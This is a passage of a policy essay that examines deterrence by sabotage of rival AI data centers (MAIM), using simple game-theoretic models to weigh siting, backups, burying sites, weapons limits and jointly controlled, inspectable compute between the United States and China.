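Exposed buildings are only one weakness of AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

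But David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that damaging a building is easier than stopping the project inside it. The paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges, and its many operators could switch it off once they noticed an attack.

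Abecassis had also watched tabletop exercises in which participants play governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, though more slowly, and he had yet to see spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop the work. He warned that this was a limited sample. Players also lose nothing real when a data center is destroyed, so they may continue where an actual government would stop.

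In an early critique of MAIM, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised the problem of how many targets an attacker would have to hit. Mazarr later summarised their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But so much American computing power is on a handful of campuses that an attacker could do a lot of harm with fewer strikes. Whether that would be enough depends on what the surviving sites could still do.

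How much an attack helps the attacker also depends on how far ahead the victim was. If China were six months behind, a six-month delay to the American project would let it catch up. But the attacker would have to be willing to attack again, and each attack would give the victim more reason to protect its chips and retaliate. Roughly this happened in Abecassis's exercises, where the players' sabotage slowed the race but did not deter anyone from taking part.

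### Whether algorithms now matter more than chips

An attack on data centers destroys chips, but progress in AI also comes from better algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run their models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of them advanced the frontier.

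Today's largest sites could do that many operations very quickly. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table shows roughly how long 10²⁶ operations would take if a whole site worked on one training run and its chips achieved 40 percent of that speed. The Russian figure is for the three supercomputers Yandex announced in 2021, which had about 3,800 older Nvidia A100 chips in total.

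| Site or cluster | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | 2 days |
| Horinger, China | 81,000 | 5 weeks |
| A hypothetical smaller cluster | 20,000 | 5 months |
| Yandex's three supercomputers, Russia | 1,200 | Almost 7 years |

If Kaplan's figures roughly hold for the next generation of models, an attacker could destroy the five largest American sites and still leave plenty of others able to train one. A cluster of 20,000 chips is less than a seventieth of the size of Colossus 2, so it would be much harder to spot from above. Huawei's site at Horinger is also large enough to train such a model, so the smaller size of China's data centers doesn't prove that China can't race.

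Training the finished model is only part of the work, though. Researchers find better algorithms by trying out ideas, most of which fail, and the tests use a lot of chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Karthik Tadepalli argues that the growth of Anthropic's research compute explains much of its recent acceleration, and that less than half of the speed-up came from AI itself, against METR's estimate of 80 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

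Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

According to this equation, a laboratory that lost half its research chips but none of its staff would still progress at 73 percent of its former speed. If it lost 90 percent of its chips, it would progress at about 35 percent. But if AI agents did all the research, destroying 90 percent of the chips would also remove about 90 percent of the researchers, since the agents run on chips too, and progress would fall to a tenth of its former speed. An attack on chips would therefore do the most damage to an intelligence recursion, which is what MAIM's proponents most want to deter.

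The equation is a simplification, and nobody has tested it on a laboratory that suddenly lost most of its chips. The staff would presumably keep their most promising experiments and drop the rest, so progress might slow less than the equation predicts.

Algorithms would survive an attack. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better hardware and methods of training across scattered sites will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for going beyond the current frontier. They conclude that it is hard to see how MAIM would stop such advances. MAIM's defender in the comments suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralized anyway. This would be a much bigger promise than leaving existing sites unprotected, because each government would have to stop its companies from training models in smaller buildings.

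### Limits that a rival can see

A racing state can be deterred only if it knows roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the trigger. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this point gradually, without any single step seeming to justify a war. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and that share could rise from 60 percent to 95 percent without anyone announcing it.

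Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

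Unlike a pilot, who knows where the border is, AI developers often don't know what their next model will be able to do. Abecassis notes that they have been unable to predict even how good it will be at finding software flaws, and that users can extend its abilities after training by giving it better tools. A laboratory could therefore cross a rival's limit by accident. He also cites the view that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years.

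The rival also has to see what is happening. In AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes how American intelligence might notice China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was racing ahead. The Americans might also count the chips correctly but miss a new kind of model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Better spying would reduce such mistakes, but spies who can monitor a laboratory's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the laboratory's government would try hard to keep them out.

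Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM, which they say would reduce the danger through inspections and talks. They are right that intelligence agencies would make mistakes even without an agreement to keep data centers exposed. But such an agreement would make false alarms more dangerous, because each government could easily act on one by attacking the other side's data centers.

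Inspections are also hard to obtain. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them under threat of attack. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish conduct that it needs the inspections to detect. It would have to threaten something it could already see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI.

Even invited inspectors have trouble interpreting what they see. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its October assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. A foreign intelligence service might steal the unredacted documents, but it would then have to decide whether to risk a war over material that had left Anthropic's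 own researchers uncertain.

AI companies have begun to suggest steps that might help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures, but he warned that the measure leaves out the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. These proposals and disclosures are voluntary and come from American companies, so they would reassure China only if China could check them.

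### Why a racer might carry on

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that even a credible threat would stop a determined state. A government loses its project whether it halts the work or rivals attack it, so it might as well try. This makes deterrence by denial difficult, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100, the effort of trying for it at minus 10, and giving up at zero. It should then race unless it thinks its rivals have more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it.

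If its rivals would also punish it by destroying something else worth 100, the threshold drops to 45 percent. Abecassis expects MAIM to need such threats, because sabotage alone is unlikely to guarantee failure. The standoff would then depend on threatening a wider war, which MAIM's proponents want to reserve for the top of the escalation ladder.

The RAND researchers overlook that a state that gives up racing can keep its data centers and use them for ordinary business, while a state that is stopped by an attack could lose them. If the data centers are worth 40 to the state, and an attack would destroy them along with the project, the state should race only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is below about 64 percent. In this case the chips do act as hostages, but only if the rival is ready to wreck the whole site, since corrupting a training run would leave the chips intact. The rival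 must also spare the site if the state doesn't race.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The racer would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it hardened its sites despite warnings, it would also reveal its intentions. All of this might buy time, but a government that was promised deterrence would not get it.

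Fear of losing control of the AI might seem likely to restrain a racer as well. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that it would not. The paper first considers a nuclear power that is thinking of striking first. Its attack disarms the enemy with probability *π*, has a fixed cost *I*, and brings retaliation worth *D* if it fails. The prize would have to be worth at least

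*V\** = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ *π*

If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must be worth 122 to justify an attack with a 90 percent chance of success, and 1,020 to justify one with an even chance. The threat of retaliation is therefore a strong deterrent. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, however, *D* disappears from the calculation. Waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, because the rival may build the dangerous system anyway, so even an enormous *D* gives a state no reason to wait. MAIM could change this result if waiting states could disable the rival's project. If they could only delay it, the incentive to race would return.

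The states that are supposed to carry out the attacks may themselves be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that the United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or nuclear warhead, so a strike meant only for a data center might look like the start of a nuclear war. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, urges the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone steals its model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure. A government that took this advice would be trying to prevent the attacks that MAIM relies on.

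Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. They think either might take the risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it were clear that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. By then the attacker might have little time left to act. Covert sabotage would be less likely to start a war, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it can deter even if no one can tell who did it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, the threat of missiles would be the only deterrent left.

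Besides the 70 percent chance that China would fear being disempowered, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. The figures are one analyst's judgment, and adding ten points to each raises the result to 39 percent, while subtracting ten lowers it to 15 percent. Delaney treats the three as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. He also thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

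### Whether restraint would be rewarded

Schelling's rule that a threat needs a promise applies to threats against data centers. A state that gives up racing wants to know that its rivals will leave its remaining chips alone, even though it could use them to start racing again. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American AI projects while continuing to build its own. But he expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI.

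That bargain would need inspections, and without them each side might mistakenly attack a rival that had held back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that constant suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr now says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace came from neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. Under MAIM, a first strike would become the normal means of enforcement.

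Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. A government that shared their view of superintelligence might well agree. But they cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed China or United States would react to similar action.

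No government has promised to spare a rival that holds back. In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends that American officials rehearse how and when the government might step in to keep China from building AGI. If a surprise breakthrough brought China close to building AGI first, he thinks Washington should consider military strikes on the data centers involved, including preventive ones. A Chinese official reading the report would find a clear threat but no assurance that China would be spared if it held back.

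Mazarr instead proposes that both countries formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that there is too little trust for such promises to solve the problem alone. The promises would also remove the threat that is supposed to discourage a race. A government that wanted both the commitment and the threat would have to say that it would attack only a recursion, and be able to distinguish one from other AI progress.

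### Unequal compute

Estimates of AI compute by country are incomplete, but they all show a large American lead. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15 percent. They thought the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The largest sites that Epoch AI has since mapped suggest a similar or wider gap. Russia has very little AI compute; Yandex's three supercomputers, as announced, had less than a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

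Russia therefore has almost nothing of comparable worth to offer as a hostage. It could attack American data centers knowing that it would lose far less if its own were attacked. The poorer state in the earlier model had a strong preventive motive for the same reason. Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, acknowledge that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. To deter Russia, the United States would have to threaten something other than chips, and Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

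An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not solve this. Leaving American data centers without armour to reassure China would also expose them to everyone else, including Russia, which would not be bound by the agreement.

China has more to lose than Russia but much less than the United States. If each country lost the same share of its chips, the American lead would stay the same in relative terms, but if each lost nearly all of them, the lead would almost disappear. China would therefore have more to gain from a large exchange of attacks than from a small one. Delaney points out that a country short of chips may be unable to compete even with the same models, so stealing American models might not be enough for China, which gives it a reason to attack the chips.

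The United States, which owns most of the exposed chips, has the least reason to want a rule that keeps them exposed. Two of the three RAND researchers who first criticised MAIM have since recommended protecting AI infrastructure instead. Mazarr would conceal and disperse parts of it, harden likely targets and build in spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with better defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they present their strategy as a way to avoid disaster without trying to win the race or slow it down.

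## How siting, backups, hardening and arms limits change the incentive to strike

Whether a government wants to protect its AI industry or leave it exposed, someone must decide where to put the data centers, which kinds of work share a building, and how much to copy, bury or spread out. In the two-rival model, these decisions change the value of a state's own exposed asset (*L*), its gain from destroying the rival's (*G*), the chance that the victim's retaliation succeeds (*r*) and the cost of a wider conflict (*K*).

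The table starts with two states that have equal compute and are likely to retaliate if attacked, then changes the numbers to show the effect each choice might have. All the numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. The last column shows how likely a state must think an attack by its rival is before it prefers to strike first.

| Choice | *L* | *G* | *r* | *K* | The state strikes if *q* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
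| No change | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | 30 | above 0.69 |
| Remote sites | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | 10 | above 0.53 |
| Sites near cities | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | 60 | above 0.80 |
| Armed forces share the sites | 100 | 80 | 0.7 | 30 | above 0.27 |
| Both states have backups or armour | 50 | 40 | 0.9 | 30 | above 0.80 |
| Only the state deciding has them | 50 | 80 | 0.9 | 30 | anything, even 0 |
| A doubtful threat of massive retaliation | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | 80 | above 0.83 |
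| Limits on surprise weapons | 100 | 80 | 0.95 | 30 | above 0.83 |

### Remote sites and city sites

Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to build large AI data centers far from cities, and Delaney gives the same advice to anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race. Delaney also advises keeping the sites away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to escalation.

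Putting data centers in remote places lowers *K* in the model. An attacker who expects to kill a few night-shift technicians has less to fear from the victim's anger than one who expects to kill thousands of people in a suburb, so striking becomes more tempting. With *K* at 10 instead of 30, each state would strike once it thought the other was 53 percent likely to attack. A remote campus that a rival could destroy with almost no deaths would be a first-strike target, much like a missile silo in North Dakota.

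Retaliation against a remote site would also kill fewer civilians, which makes the threat of it more credible. A president might be more willing to bomb a compound in Inner Mongolia than a district of Shanghai. If this raised *r* from 0.9 to 0.95, the threshold would climb back to 74 percent, slightly above where it started. Remote siting also saves lives if deterrence fails. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people at a city site and 20 at a remote one. Expected deaths from attacks on the site would then be lower at the remote location unless building there made an attack at least fifty times as likely. This calculation excludes deaths in any wider war.

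Building data centers near cities discourages attack because a strike would endanger civilians. A government that did this on purpose would be using its own citizens as a shield, without their consent. Hostages, such as an exposed city, restrain the government that owns them, whereas a shield restrains the attacker and leaves the owner free to continue the project that frightened the attacker. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids governments to shield military objectives with civilians and requires them to avoid, where feasible, placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas.

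Shielding may not work either. Kyiv's data centers stood in a crowded capital, and Russia hit them anyway.

### Separating military from civilian computing

US agencies and infrastructure operators have begun to rely on AI tools for everyday decisions, cybersecurity and emergencies. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) observes that this has made the data centers behind those tools more valuable targets for physical attack. If a data center runs both military planning and a commercial training project, a rival that attacks it only to stop the training would also weaken the military. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

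Moving the military work elsewhere would help with both problems. The victim's forces could still retaliate in full, which would keep *r* high, and the victim could more easily recognise a strike on the training site as an attempt to stop the training. Wildeford and Delaney mention that states trying to uphold MAIM might agree to make their AI infrastructure more specialised, which would make the separation harder to reverse.

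The drawback of singling out data centers for protection is that an enemy then knows which ones to hit. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) reports that Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations in October 2026 that sort critical data centers into three categories by the consequences of an attack. The top category, K1, covers sites whose damage could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more. A list of K1 sites would be as useful to Ukrainian planners as to Russian ones. The ministry wants these sites underground or in bunkers, and wants data centers to be harder to see from the air.

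Emirati officials are considering something similar and may put their most sensitive facilities, such as military data centers, inside mountains, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese report based on people familiar with the plans. Hardening only military computing would resemble the ABM Treaty, which let each superpower defend some of its missiles while leaving nearly all its cities undefended. It would protect the computing that helps a country retaliate while leaving the computing that might produce superintelligence open to attack.

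But a mountain full of military chips could also be used to train a superintelligence, and nobody could stop the training. A rival would therefore want a way to count the chips inside and a limit on their number, like the superpowers' limit of 100 interceptors per site.

### Backups

Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, has described three levels of protection for its data centers: first a backup site with copies of the data, then computing capacity at several sites far apart, and finally underground construction (Meduza, *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers*, 2026).

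Backup copies are by far the cheapest of the three. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A training checkpoint is several times larger, but still tiny compared with a data center's storage. Amazon's customers in the Gulf permanently lost only the data they had not stored elsewhere.

Copies lower *G* because the model survives an attack on the building. They can also remove the incentive to attack before a usable copy leaves the site. If the owner sends a checkpoint elsewhere every hour from the first day of training, an attacker has no deadline to beat.

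Chips are much harder to back up. Meduza reports that Russian industry sources estimated it would take up to six months to replace the equipment Ukraine knocked out at Yandex. An owner could keep spare chips at another site, but idle chips are expensive. If the owner uses them, they add to the computing power that worries the rival.

In the model, backups reduce the incentive to strike if both states have them. Each state then has less to lose and less to gain, so the wider conflict matters more to the decision, and the threshold for striking rises to 80 percent. If only one state has backups, the result is worse than if neither did. That state risks half as much but can still gain as much as before, so an unprovoked strike brings it a net gain of 5. Its rival can work this out and may decide to strike first. Copying weights costs so little that both sides will presumably do it, but spare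 chips and armour are expensive enough that one side might have them years before the other.

Each backup copy is also another target for theft. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article says theft is arguably a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap between countries without destroying anything. Delaney accordingly advises MAIM's supporters not to pursue "cybersecurity level 5", protection meant to withstand the best state hackers, so that rivals could see more of each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. But a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can get into may also be open to other governments, and perhaps to criminals.

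### What it costs to bury a data center

Hendrycks and colleagues thought burying data centers would push costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the sites are hard to bury because they are so large and give off so much heat.

A newer estimate is much lower. Denis Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting estimates that an underground data center costs 30 to 40 percent more than a surface one of similar capacity and reliability, according to ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026). The extra money pays for mining, waterproofing and ventilation.

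Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 1,037 megawatts of IT power. World Economic Forum (2026) cites an average American development cost of about $11.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, the buildings, power and cooling for a site that size would cost roughly $12 billion. Burying it would add $3.6 billion to $4.9 billion, about a tenth of the $39.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates the campus has cost so far, including chips.

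The delay from burying a data center would cost more than the digging. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or about $5 billion for a site the size of New Carlisle. The first buildings there took sixteen months. If building underground took three to five times as long, as Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, the site would open 2.7 to 5.3 years late, at a cost of very roughly $14 billion to $28 billion. A company in a race might care more about the lost time than the money. If the record for computing capacity at one site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than twentyfold during even the shorter delay.

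The two estimates of building costs also seem to assume different attackers. Meduza's report on Rostelecom describes protection against drones and certain missiles, while Hendrycks and colleagues have the United States and China in mind. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain, and in June 2025 American aircraft attacked it with their heaviest bunker-busting bombs. A data center is harder to seal off than a centrifuge hall because it uses a huge amount of electricity and has to shed it all as heat. Spending an extra 30 or 40 percent on construction might give a data center good protection against Iran but very little against the United States.

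Nobody has much experience of putting data centers underground at scale. Oracle announced plans in 2021 for a cloud site 50 metres underground in Israel, and a Russian provider runs a data center in a former Soviet bunker outside Moscow. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, calls such places a specialised niche and an expensive solution.

Spreading chips out is the main alternative to burying them. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported in September that the Emirates were rethinking their 5-gigawatt campus. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes a plan to replace the single ten-square-mile complex with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. Some of it may go underground, with air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power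 and cooling. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection against air attack. G42, the Emirati company in charge, has said only that construction is on schedule and that it keeps the details under review.

If computing capacity is split among ten small sites instead of concentrated in one large one, an attacker must hit more sites to get the same result. Each strike gains less, and an attack big enough to matter starts to look like a war, which lowers *G* and raises *K*. But very large training runs work best with the chips close together, and other countries can track one enormous campus by satellite more easily than dozens of ordinary-looking buildings.

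### Why armour alarms a rival

Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state hardened its data centers while refusing to negotiate and ignoring milder sabotage, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider what to do next.

In the model's one-sided case, the protected state can attack with less to fear, which is one reason for alarm. Another is that construction takes years and everyone can watch it, so a rival knows roughly when it will lose its chance to intervene and has a reason to attack before then. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran would enter a "zone of immunity" once enough of its enrichment had moved into Fordow, and he argued for deciding on military action before that happened. Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, which suggests that governments can resist this pressure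 for a long time.

The RAND basing studies treat protection as a cheap way to make an attack less tempting. The remedy RAND trusted most was to move aircraft away before an attack arrived, and air forces still do this. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States moved B-1 bombers out of Britain in October 2026. A data center can't be moved this way, so its owner would have to rely on distance, concrete and spare capacity.

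Whose advice applies depends on what a rival fears from a site that survives. The Soviet Union could tolerate sheltered American bombers because they would probably attack only if it started a war. China might not think it could tolerate a sheltered American intelligence recursion, because the recursion would keep threatening China however peacefully China behaved. American cities also stayed exposed when the bombers were protected, so the Soviet government kept its leverage. If the United States buried its training sites, China would lose its most direct way of stopping the project and might have to threaten something much worse.

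Thin protection might be acceptable to both sides. Blast walls, jamming equipment and drone defences would keep out terrorists and weaker states without stopping a superpower's missiles, much like Moscow's interceptors. This would ease one of the worst problems with agreed exposure, which is that a site open to attack by China is open to attack by everybody. It would not help against Russia, which has plenty of missiles. An agreement could allow walls but forbid deep excavation, which satellites could detect fairly easily.

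### Threatening retaliation instead

A government can threaten retaliation within a day, while building physical defenses takes years. Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardens its data centers, and keeps rivals uncertain about how advanced its AI is. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

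The threat works by raising *K*, and it need not be very believable to have some effect. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 if the United States carried out the threat, and sees a 5 percent chance of that happening. That adds 50 to *K* and raises the threshold from 69 to 83 percent. The gain that would justify an unprovoked attack rises from 120 to 170.

The name recalls the policy that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced in January 1954, under which the United States would rely on its power to retaliate "by means and at places of our choosing". Critics doubted that any president would start a nuclear war over a small provocation, and the Kennedy administration looked for more flexible responses. Covert sabotage of a training run would be a very small provocation. If the United States let a few such incidents pass, rivals would learn roughly how much they could get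 away with.

If the threat of retaliation did deter a strike, it would also protect a race to superintelligence instead of discouraging one. A Chinese government that believed its survival was at stake might strike anyway, and the promised retaliation would make the outcome far worse than if the United States had made no threat.

### Limiting the weapons

Instead of restricting how owners protect their data centers, as agreed exposure does, governments could restrict the weapons that might hit those data centers by surprise. If a recursion would take months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a rival who wants to interrupt one does not need a weapon that arrives in minutes. Weapons that fast are mostly useful for striking before the victim can respond, which makes governments afraid to wait.

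The United States and the Soviet Union made a bargain of this kind in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, when they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Soviet leaders had worried that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach them in around ten minutes. A similar limit today, perhaps alongside shared warning arrangements, would give a victim more time to confirm an attack and respond. In the model, increasing *r* from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the threshold to 83 percent without leaving either side's chips more exposed.

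China never joined that treaty, and the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. China has since come to rely on these missiles for a possible war over Taiwan, and it is unlikely to give them up to protect data centers. Drones, which did much of the damage in 2026, are too cheap and numerous to count, and nobody can count cyberweapons. A narrower ban on conventional warheads for intercontinental missiles looks more practical. As long as inspectors could tell conventional warheads from nuclear ones, it would at least prevent a strike meant only for a data center from looking like the start of a nuclear war.

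A promise not to attack certain places is simpler than a limit on weapons. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. The United States and China could make a similar promise that covers data centers serving hospitals and banks but excludes the largest training sites. They would then have to stop each other from moving training to the protected sites.

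### Monitored and jointly controlled compute

A rival who can interrupt a project slowly, and by agreement, has less need to be able to bomb it. The most detailed plan along these lines comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would:

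- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations;
- approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites;
- restrict research into better algorithms.

At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant controls on the chips might later replace some of their work.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the ban would allow. Sixteen H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. Small unmonitored clusters would therefore not matter much unless algorithms improved a great deal.

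Large monitored sites are a bigger worry because a government that expelled the inspectors might finish a forbidden run before its rivals had agreed on a response. The chips at Colossus 2, for example, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour. The coalition would have to make big sites slow to misuse, perhaps by removing the fast connections between chips. Otherwise its members would again have to threaten air strikes. Gathering chips into fewer places would also create better targets. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, already expect the largest campuses to become strategic high-value targets.

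Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and that it would give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets. Unlike a bargain between Washington and Beijing to stay exposed, it does deal with third countries. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years, so they want nearly every state to join.

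Joint control would go further than inspection by letting several states shut the chips down. For example, the chips might run only with regular authorisation from each government, so that any of them could halt the work by withholding it. Schelling described a similar arrangement, in which business partners who distrust each other put separate padlocks on one vault. A shutdown destroys nothing, so the owner can get its computing back by changing course, and a threat works only if it comes with that kind of promise. A shutdown is also much less likely than a missile to start a war, and a government that can shut the chips down at any time has no reason to do it early.

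A government could abuse the power to shut down a rival's chips to win a dispute over trade or Taiwan. If every shutdown stopped both countries' chips, each would have a reason not to use it lightly, but the United States has many more chips and would lose far more each day. Hackers from a third country might also try to trigger a shutdown. No army would let an enemy switch off its computers, so military work would have to run elsewhere, with some limit on its size. And an owner who holds the building could eventually find a way to disconnect the controls.

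Joint control might also settle the dispute over hardening. A rival objects to a buried data center mainly because it can no longer stop what happens inside. If the rival had inspectors in the building and could halt the chips itself, it could let the owner build at any depth, and might even welcome protection against attacks by third countries. Before agreeing, it would want to know that the shutdown would still work if the owner expelled the inspectors.
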